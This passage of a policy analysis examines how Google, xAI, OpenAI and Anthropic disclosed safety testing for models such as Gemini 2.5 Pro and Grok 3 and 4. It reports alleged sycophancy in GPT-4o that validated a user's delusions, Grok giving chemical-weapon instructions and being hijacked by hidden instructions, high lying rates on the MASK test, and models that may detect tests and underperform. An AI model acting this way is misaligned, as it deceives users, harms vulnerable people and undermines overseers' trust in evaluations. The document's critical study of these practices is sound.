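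Plaintiffs make the stronger accusation that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to create emotional dependence. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, sued with help from the Tech Justice Law Project and alleges that the model encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while it preys on vulnerable people. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In the case over Adam Raine's death, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*).

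These are allegations, not court findings, and some concern events before the April update. Lines first told the model about his belief on 1 March 2025 and attempted suicide on 28 March, four weeks before OpenAI released HH. If his complaint quotes the conversations accurately, GPT-4o was already validating delusions in March, and the April update made the fault more obvious.

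## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model card three weeks after launch

A month before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short model card 22 days after launch and the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities after 34 days. Google maintained that it had tested the model before release and kept its promises. Its own documents leave some doubt about the testing and support the criticism that it broke one of its promises.

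### From launch to technical report

Google launched the model on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". TIME reported that August that Google had opened the model within days to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. Google said in a post on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

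On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a card with the production launch. She also said Google had already run safety tests.

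Fortune had also asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had evaluated the model. Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini, but that the spokesperson did not address the question in their statement.

Google published the first model card on 16 April, by which time it was calling the model a "preview". On 28 April it replaced the card with a much longer version, which it revised on 9 May to cover an updated model, Preview 05-06. In June it made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available and published a technical report on the Gemini 2 family.

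### Six pages or eight

Press reports disagree about the length of the first card. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, count six pages, while TIME counts eight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, and the seventh contains only a line of text and a six-item list. Both counts are defensible, since the file has eight pages and six of them have substantial text.

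Only about a page and a half of the model card concerns safety. Google gave almost as much space to a table of benchmark scores comparing the model with five rivals, including DeepSeek-R1.

### What each version disclosed

The table compares the three documents. The middle column describes the longer card as Google revised it on 9 May.

| | First card (16 April) | Longer card (28 April, revised 9 May) | Technical report (June) |
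|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Cover and 7 pages | Cover and 17 pages | Covers several models |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No results; a report "coming soon" | Results in four areas | Updated results in the same areas |
| Google's safety framework | One bullet point | About nine pages | A long section |
| Hacking ability | No results | Alert threshold reached; 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | Alert threshold reached; 6 of 12 hard challenges solved |
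| Outside testers | None mentioned | Mentioned for weapons tests, without names | Methods and findings described, without names |

In the first card, Google mentions evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team". These were Google's own staff, though a hurried reader might think they came from outside the company.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. If a model crosses it, Google has to prepare for the possibility that a successor will reach that level.

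The revised version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Google thought a revision might reach that level within the next few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

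The evidence came partly from 48 challenges that Google had modelled on real attacks. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced security professional. This warning was the most important omission from the first card. Google disclosed it almost five weeks after the public began using the model.

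Google reported no alerts in the other three areas. In the tests on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gave detailed and accurate answers, and Google acknowledged that it might lower some barriers for people with few resources. But the model did not consistently get them past the most difficult steps. Google had no in-depth expert test of its own for chemical weapons and left that subject partly to the unnamed outsiders. On the challenges Google uses to judge whether a model could undermine human control, the model solved only 2 of 5 on acting without detection and 2 of 11 on understanding and manipulating its own situation.

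The longer card gives conflicting scores for the fourth area, automating AI research. A table in the May revision gives the model an average score of 0.73, where 1 corresponds to a good human solution, while the text still puts its average at roughly 10 to 30% of expert performance. Google noted that it had recalculated the table with METR's method, but apparently did not update the text. The error does not change the conclusion that the model was below the threshold, but it suggests that Google was still working on the results after publishing them.

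The routine safety scores also changed. In the first card, Google reported that the March model broke the company's content rules in response to images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the May revision, that improvement fell to 0.8 points for the same model, while the improvement on text prompts grew from 3.6 to 7.0 points. Google explained that it had improved the tests and that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. That is a legitimate reason, but both cards give only the difference from an older model, so a reader cannot tell how often either model broke the rules.

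### Whether Google had finished its tests

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager". Kahn and Nolan report that he suggested two explanations on X for the missing results. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them on 16 April. Or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users.

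Google's statements at the time suggest that it was holding back results. Doshi said that Google had run the tests and would publish the card with the production launch. In the first card, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", including tests under its safety framework. It also said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after general availability.

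But Google published its results on dangerous capabilities on 28 April, when the model was still a preview, so a policy of waiting for general availability cannot fully explain the delay. Google may have given in to criticism, and it may also have needed the weeks before that to finish the tests or write them up.

The documents' wording gives some support to the suspicion that tests were unfinished. On 2 April, Google's spokesperson named "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" as the pre-release tests. In the model card, these are separate from the tests under the safety framework, although the spokesperson did not claim to give a complete list. The phrase "prior to release" is also ambiguous. The card is for the "Preview", so Google may have meant the preview's release, not the launch on 25 March. The May revision omits the phrase from the corresponding sentence.

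In the revised card, Google also said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it "confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. Google would have had little need for this argument if it had had complete results for the new model on launch day, but it may have included the argument only to explain how its framework works in general.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Google had probably finished its routine tests for harmful content by 25 March and then held back the results until it had a card ready. For dangerous capabilities, it probably relied at least partly on the results for Gemini 2.0 and finished testing the new model later. This is an inference, which Google could confirm or refute by publishing its test dates.

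If Google did have the full results at launch, that reflects better on its testing but worse on its reporting. Google would then have known that the model had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks and opened it to hundreds of millions of people without disclosing this.

### Whether an "experimental" release is a deployment

Doshi's argument is partly reasonable. Developers learn a lot from early users, and a detailed report can go out of date while a model is still changing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on one programming test rose from 70.4% to 75.6% between the March and May versions, while its scores on several other tests fell slightly. If Google had let a few hundred selected people try the model under supervision, few critics would have demanded a full report first.

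Anyone could use the model after its release in March 2025, and by mid-April Google was promoting it to American college students. A malicious user could ask it for help with a cyberattack, regardless of what Google called the release.

The model card that Google published on 16 April described the experimental model of 25 March, which people had already been using for three weeks. Google ran the card's benchmark tests on that model. In a footnote to the May revision, it explained that the model called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the first card was now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". User feedback may have helped Google with later versions, but it did not change the model described in the first card.

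If a model card is due only at the production launch, a company can offer a model to the public and replace it with the next one without ever having to publish a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these documents, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote states that Google released that model "as an experimental model only".

A promise to assess risks before deployment is meant to protect people from harm, so for that purpose a model is deployed once the public can use it, even if Google calls it "experimental" to warn customers that it could change or disappear. By this standard, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Google had taken even longer to publish a card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it had also first released as experimental.

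### The parliamentarians' letter

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME reported 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They include the former defence secretary Des Browne and the internet campaigner Beeban Kidron, both members of the House of Lords. Others sit in the House of Commons or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had asked their members of parliament to sign. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

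The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and made three demands:

- Google should define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outside groups that tested the model, and give the exact dates of their tests.

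The letter slightly exaggerates the delay. It says the "minimal" model card came a month after the launch, but the short card came after 22 days, and the version published after about a month was much longer. The letter is right, though, that Google had given no real detail about outside testing, which was true of both cards.

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Its spokesperson told TIME that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Besides UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the spokesperson named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

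However, Google told TIME that it shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. The institute's findings could help Google improve safeguards or later versions but could not influence the decision to launch.

The other outside tests probably came too late as well. In its June technical report, Google described tests by outside groups for risks involving weapons, hacking, deception and harm to society. The groups had several weeks with Preview 05-06, which Google released six weeks after the launch. They found the model capable at hacking tasks, but judged its answers on weapons too general to help an attacker in practice. Google paid the groups and let them turn off the safety filters, so the tests may well have been useful. But Google did not claim that any outsider had tested the model before the launch on 25 March.

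### Paragraphs I and VIII of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments have separate paragraphs on assessing risks and on explaining who took part in the assessment. The case against Google is much stronger on the second.

In paragraph I, Google promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. A late model card does not break that promise, because the paragraph does not require a company to publish anything. Google would have broken it by launching the model without assessing its risks, but there is no good evidence that it did. Google says it tested and red-teamed the model, and that an internal council reviewed the results and decided on the release. Critics have not produced a witness or document that contradicts this.

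It is hard to say whether results for Gemini 2.0 count as an assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google designed its alert thresholds so that it could forecast from an earlier model's results, and the forecast was right, since the new model reached none of the critical levels. But Google also says it runs new tests when a model's capabilities improve exceptionally, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was such a large improvement that Google eventually ran the whole set. If Google ran them only after the launch, it took a risk that this policy was meant to prevent.

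The British institute's late access does not prove that Google breached paragraph I, because companies only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of the paragraph because the report was late and its first version did not mention outside testing, but those are failures of reporting. On the public evidence, a breach is possible but unproven.

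Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google published nothing about outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 34 days after launch. The longer card of 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" but did not identify them or describe how they worked. The June report explained their methods but did not state whether any government had been involved. Google did not answer that question until August, nearly five months after Fortune had asked it directly.

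Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, and Google could argue that it promises only a description of the company's general practice, not of each model's testers. Google had already described its outside testing programme in its earlier report on Gemini 1.5. It may also have had reasons to keep some names confidential, although it later released three of them without apparent difficulty.

Neither defence justifies Google's silence about governments, because it could have answered Fortune in one sentence. Google broke paragraph VIII in substance during the months it left the question open, although it can argue that it complied in the end, since there was no deadline. The parliamentarians' third demand goes further than the paragraph, because the Seoul text does not require companies to give the dates of outside tests.

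The White House commitments of 2023 include a more direct promise to publish a report, and they apply to models more powerful overall than the existing frontier. Nolan and Kahn conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly such a model. In the table from Google's first card, it beats its listed rivals on Humanity's Last Exam and on single attempts at hard science questions. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on real programming tasks (70.3% against 63.8%), and GPT-4.5 was more accurate on short factual questions. Google's claim to lead "by meaningful margins" makes it hard for the company to argue that the model was out of scope. The longer card provided much of what the commitments call for, and they set no deadline, so Google was late but did not clearly break its promise.

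### The cards for Gemini 3 and a disputed update

Google's reporting became more punctual after this. In its list of model cards, the entries for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (17 December 2025) are all dated the day the model launched. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more essential information than earlier cards contained. A separate document on dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, explains how Google identifies scenarios for severe harm and how uncertain its estimates of that harm are.

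But on 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on difficult problems, without publishing new results on its risks. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, describes the episode. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

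When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that more safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on this new model from the start, and that for seven days Google had pointed users to an evaluation of the older model.

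The timing makes this plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. The jump in the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of it would come from Deep Think using more computation than the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was wrong, and it published the relevant card a week late. Even if not, Google released a much stronger system without publishing the additional tests it said it had run.

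Bankston had foreseen this kind of problem in April 2025. He worried that publishing a full report only "once per model family" would leave specialised versions without their own results, though they can behave very differently from the model they come from. The original Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own card, so Google knew how to report on this mode separately.

Some newer cards are published on time but give little detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) recommends the model for programming and for business processes that last several weeks. For known limitations and the approach to testing, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, which came out five months earlier. This saves repetition when nothing has changed, but readers have to trust that the old description still fits a more capable model.

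Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon much more than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company first offered Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. These partners had the model for 13 days before its model card appeared, which Google's list dates to 13 October. Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) the same day.

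Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also far longer than anything Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. It runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and another on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them.

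## xAI: Grok 3 without a system card and a missed deadline

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. xAI never published a model card for Grok 3, which it had launched five weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also finished its promised safety framework more than three months after its own deadline. Eight days later, it released a model that exceeded one of the framework's two numerical limits.

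### The launch of Grok 3

xAI presented Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1. In the launch post, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company said it had trained the model with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. An early version had topped Chatbot Arena, the public ranking also known as LM Arena. Without step-by-step reasoning, Grok 3 answered 75.4% of a set of very hard science questions, about ten points more than the best rival in xAI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With reasoning, it scored 93.3% on a recent mathematics competition, when xAI let it answer each question 64 times and counted the most common answer.

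If these claims were right, Grok 3 was a frontier model under the Seoul commitments' definition, so xAI could not have defended the missing system card by saying the model wasn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1.

In the long post's only sentence on safety, xAI mentions the risk management framework it had released the week before and says it is "particularly interested" in better ways to supervise models and make them resist attacks. The post gives no results from tests for dangerous capabilities and does not say whether anyone had run them.

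Elon Musk told viewers of the presentation that Grok 3 was "kind of a beta" and that they should expect some imperfections at first, according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). xAI said the model was still in training. Google made much the same argument for its "experimental" release, and the argument has the same weakness here, because paying users of X, Musk's social network, could use Grok 3 immediately. xAI was also already extending access to all Grok users, with usage limits.

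xAI did not later publish a system card for Grok 3. In July, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released Grok 4 and earlier versions without disclosing any safety testing. The company did not answer Fortune's questions about a system card.

### What users found in the first weeks

Within a week, a user found an instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked for confirmation. According to Fortune (2025), he also said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. He thought the episode showed the value of keeping the prompts visible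 to users.

He had a point, since few companies let outsiders read these instructions, and letting them do so here exposed a fault within days. But reading the prompt does not show how a model will respond when someone asks for help with a weapon. Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, alleged that Grok 3 had given him "hundreds of pages" of instructions for making chemical weapons, with lists of suppliers. He later wrote that xAI had added safeguards, though he could still get around some of them.

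VentureBeat does not report that a chemist checked the instructions, so they may have been useless. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, also covers the incident but draws on press coverage and adds no new evidence.

The best support for Ekenstam comes from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six months after Grok 3's release. In it, the company acknowledged that "previous generations of Grok" had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and that attackers could hijack them with hidden instructions. The card did not name Grok 3, but Grok 3 was Grok 4's immediate predecessor. xAI could have told users and developers about both problems in a system card in February.

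### What xAI had published for Grok 1 and Grok 2

Grok 3 was hardly a lapse from an earlier standard, because xAI had never published a real safety report.

xAI came closest to publishing a system card with its first model. Its *Announcing Grok* (3 November 2023) links to a model card and promises to work towards "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". The card, *Model Card*, is a table with five short entries. Only one touches on safety testing, mentioning that early users had tried the model, "including adversarial testing". The card gives no results and does not describe what the testers attempted.

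For Grok 2, xAI published even less. *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) compares the model with its rivals on eight tests of ability. It also describes how staff rated pairs of answers, but they were judging how well the model followed instructions and got its facts right. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI debuts new Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini language models* (2024) reported that an apparent lack of guardrails at launch let users create distasteful images.

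The practice therefore predates DeepSeek-R1 by at least five months. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments by the time of Grok 2, but it never joined the White House commitments, so it had not directly promised to publish a report on each major model.

### Two deadlines for a safety framework

xAI had two separate deadlines for its framework. The first was the Seoul commitments' deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) gives the date as 10 February. The second was one that xAI set itself.

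The document that xAI (2025) published for the Paris summit is dated 10 February, and each of its eight pages is marked "DRAFT". It has placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" in place of limits, and xAI says it will choose the tests and set the thresholds for malicious use in a future version. xAI thus met the Seoul deadline with a document that lacked most of the promised content. The Midas Project counted xAI among ten of the sixteen original signatories that had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment.

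The draft also did not apply to Grok 3, which xAI launched a week later. xAI expected it to cover only "future models not currently in development". In a disclosure attached to a later version of the framework, xAI (2025) dates the start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4 and two smaller models to about September 2024, and for Grok 4.1 to about May 2025. If a model counts as in development once its training has begun, Grok 4.1 was the first of these that the draft could have covered. Its model card is dated November 2025.

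In the draft, xAI promised an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May 2025. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that the date had passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels. The missing document was a framework, not a safety report on a model as the headline suggests. xAI (2025) had repeated the three-month promise in a second, almost identical draft dated 20 February, which would put the deadline at 20 May. It published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days after the first deadline and three months after the second.

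Press reports have confused the two deadlines. Wiggers writes that xAI published the draft at the Seoul summit "in February", and Dataconomy repeats this, but the Seoul summit took place in May 2024. Gallagher describes the August version as six months past xAI's "self-imposed" deadline. It was six months past the Seoul deadline and a little over three months past xAI's own.

### From the draft to the version of August 2025

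The table compares the first draft with the framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August.

| | Draft (10 February 2025) | Final version (20 August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models in general, "such as Grok" |
| Limits on help with weapons and hacking | Sample figures for six tests | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry; no figure for hacking |
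| Limits on loss of control | Sample figures for lying and for four measures of a model's values | The model must lie on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK |
| Public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Two on virology and biology protocols, two broader biology and weapons sets, one on hacking | The same, without one of the biology sets |
| Outside red-teaming of safeguards | Promised | No such promise |
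| An imminent threat of serious harm | xAI "would immediately notify" the police or other agencies | xAI "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted |

The August version was better in some ways. It covered models already on the market, and its two limits were specific numbers. xAI had also worked with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, to identify five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, and it used automated filters to block detailed help with them.

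In other ways xAI promised less than before. It dropped the sample limits for most tests without replacing them and weakened several commitments from "will" or "would" to "may". Both versions contain an escape clause, under which the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a particular test reveals.

xAI counted public use as part of its safety work. It wrote that having Grok on X, where anyone can see and criticise its answers, helped the company find risks quickly. That can work for embarrassing public posts. It is much less use against someone who asks for dangerous help in a private conversation, and xAI itself noted in the same document that most AI use is private.

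### Grok 4: a model card after 42 days

xAI presented Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025. Musk called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Neither Musk nor his staff mentioned this in the hour-long presentation.

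xAI again published no safety report, and this time researchers at rival companies complained publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Futurism, wrote that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier, but the researchers' central complaint, that xAI had published no safety report, was correct and easy to check.

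Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed the claim that the company had done no testing. Nolan reports that Hendrycks said xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4 but gave no results. He may well have been right, but in that case xAI probably had some results it could have published in July.

xAI dated its model card for Grok 4 20 August, the same day as the framework, which gives a documentation delay of 42 days. That is almost twice the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card has seven pages of text, and its results on biology would have mattered to the public at launch:

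| Test | Human experts | Sample limit in the February draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical questions on virology | 22.1% | 15% | 60% through the API, 71% in the consumer version |
| Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 38.4% | 20% | 47% and 44% |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | – | 30% | 43% through the API |

Grok 4 scored far above the sample limits, but it would not necessarily have failed the draft's test. xAI measured these scores with the safeguards removed, and the draft was less clear about whether the limits applied to a model with or without them. xAI concluded that Grok 4's biology skills were the "area of highest concern" and that the model needed filters to keep the risk low.

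The risk therefore depended on safeguards, and it is doubtful whether they were in place in July. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, says that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. He found that after xAI published the card, the model still explained how to make a nerve agent when asked directly, but about a week later it no longer did. His check was informal, but it conflicts with xAI's claim in the card that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests.

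Stein-Perlman suggests that xAI's test questions may have been unrealistic, for example because each one openly stated a wish to do harm. xAI describes them as queries "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. A model trained to refuse only such queries could still answer a harmful request that mentions no purpose. The card covers the versions of Grok 4 available in August, which had a new system prompt that xAI credits for much of the improvement. It does not cover how the model behaved during its first six weeks.

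xAI also changed the card without saying so. According to Stein-Perlman, the first version named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of Grok 4's hacking skills. On 21 or 22 August xAI removed the name, but kept both the date of 20 August and the claim that "third-party testing" had found the model weaker than a human professional. The reason is unknown. The edit matters because xAI had promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models.

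### The limit on lying, and a model that exceeded it

xAI's August framework set a single loss-of-control condition for releasing a model, which was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK, which Hendrycks co-authored, is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will say something it does not believe when the situation gives it a reason to.

Testers first question the model under pressure. In one case that Stein-Perlman quotes, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question neutrally in a separate conversation to find out what the model believes. If the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, the answer counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies.

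Evasive answers and refusals do not count as lies, so a model can stay under the limit of one half while answering few questions honestly. A model that lied on 490 of 1,000 questions, answered 140 honestly, and evaded or refused the other 370 would pass. According to Stein-Perlman, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

His more basic objection is that MASK has little to do with losing control of an AI system. A model that plays a dishonest salesman on request is putting obedience ahead of honesty, while the worry about loss of control is that models will secretly pursue their own aims. Such a model might behave honestly in a test to avoid suspicion. xAI conceded part of this in the framework, writing that a model may act differently if it recognises a test. Still, the rule had one real merit, because it set a numerical threshold in advance on a public test, and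 anyone could see whether a model met it.

On 28 August, eight days after publishing the rule, xAI launched a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1, as reported in eWeek's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025). This time xAI produced the documentation on time, and its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI did not mention that this was above its limit, and wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for programming and "we do not expect it to be widely used as general-purpose assistant".

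The framework has no exception for programming models, so this breached its plain wording. The reason is also weaker than it looks, because earlier in the same card xAI says that the model can be used for general chat and that it therefore ran most of Grok 4's tests on it. Gallagher argues that loss of control is a greater danger with models that act on their own, as programming agents do, than with chatbots. Another result in the card supports her concern. In a test of hijacking through malicious instructions, attackers succeeded against Grok Code Fast 1 in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

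xAI had a better defence available. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous skill that the company measured, and a less capable model can do less damage if it misbehaves. xAI made this point in the card, and it could have combined it with the framework's escape clause to argue openly for an exception. Readers would then have known that the company had considered its own rule and why it set it aside.

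The later models stayed narrowly under the limit. The figure for Grok 4 Fast comes from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers. The figure for Grok 4.1 Thinking comes from Gallagher, who mistakenly calls it an honesty rate.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
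| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% |

Grok 4.1 Thinking's score of 49% met the rule as written, but it is not clearly below one half. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample of such situations, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The score is also higher than Grok 4's, even though xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says the company trained the newer model to be honest, after relying mainly on system prompt instructions for Grok 4.

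### The end of the numerical limits

xAI kept both limits when it revised the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. Once the law took effect in January, a release like that of Grok Code Fast 1 could have had legal consequences, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

Scores soon became harder to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports using "a modified version" of MASK, but the framework's limit of one half referred to the original, and the same limit means something different on a different test. The framework let xAI change which tests it used, and xAI may have had good technical reasons for doing so.

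In the framework in force since 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) follows the European Union's code of practice and covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI makes evaluation "a precondition for release of our models for public use" and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. The framework sets no numerical thresholds, including for lying.

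This procedure is more complete than the August 2025 version and commits xAI more clearly to testing before release. It is also harder for outsiders to enforce, because only xAI can say whether it found a risk acceptable, whereas anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%.

The model cards have become longer and easier to follow. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, has more than 25 pages, with separate sections on child safety, weapons and self-harm. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* appeared on 12 August 2026. Five days later the company corrected several results, including those for MASK, and unlike in August 2025, it listed the changes on the first page.

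## Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 released with system cards

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, a week after Grok 3, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May. It published a system card on the day of each launch. Both cards give detailed results, many of them unfavourable, from tests for dangerous capabilities. But publishing a card on time does not show that the tests were good enough. Anthropic also loosened one of its security rules eight days before it launched Claude 4.

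### How Anthropic's policy ties release to testing

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards against misuse and theft into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. All of Anthropic's models before May 2025 came under the baseline, ASL-2. A model needs the stricter ASL-3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

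Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lays down four steps:

1. Staff check whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested fully. It is if it performs as though trained with at least four times as much effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated.
2. If so, they test it fully, ideally within about a month. They work out how people could misuse it, test versions without safety training, and estimate how much the results will improve before the next round.
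3. They write a report arguing that the model is far enough below each danger threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide. Before going ahead, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.
4. If staff cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold, Anthropic treats it as having crossed that threshold. It then applies ASL-3 and checks that the model does not need ASL-4.

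An inconclusive result therefore counts against the model. Anthropic promised that if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it would use equally protective interim measures or withdraw the model. It also promised to pause training comparable or stronger models until its security was adequate.

Unlike the White House, G7 and Seoul promises, the policy sets a deadline for publication. Anthropic promised to release summaries of its capability reports "when we deploy a model". It also promised model cards for "significant new models", but did not define "significant". Version 2.2 took effect only on 14 May 2025, but its change log lists no changes to these commitments after October 2024, so they probably also applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

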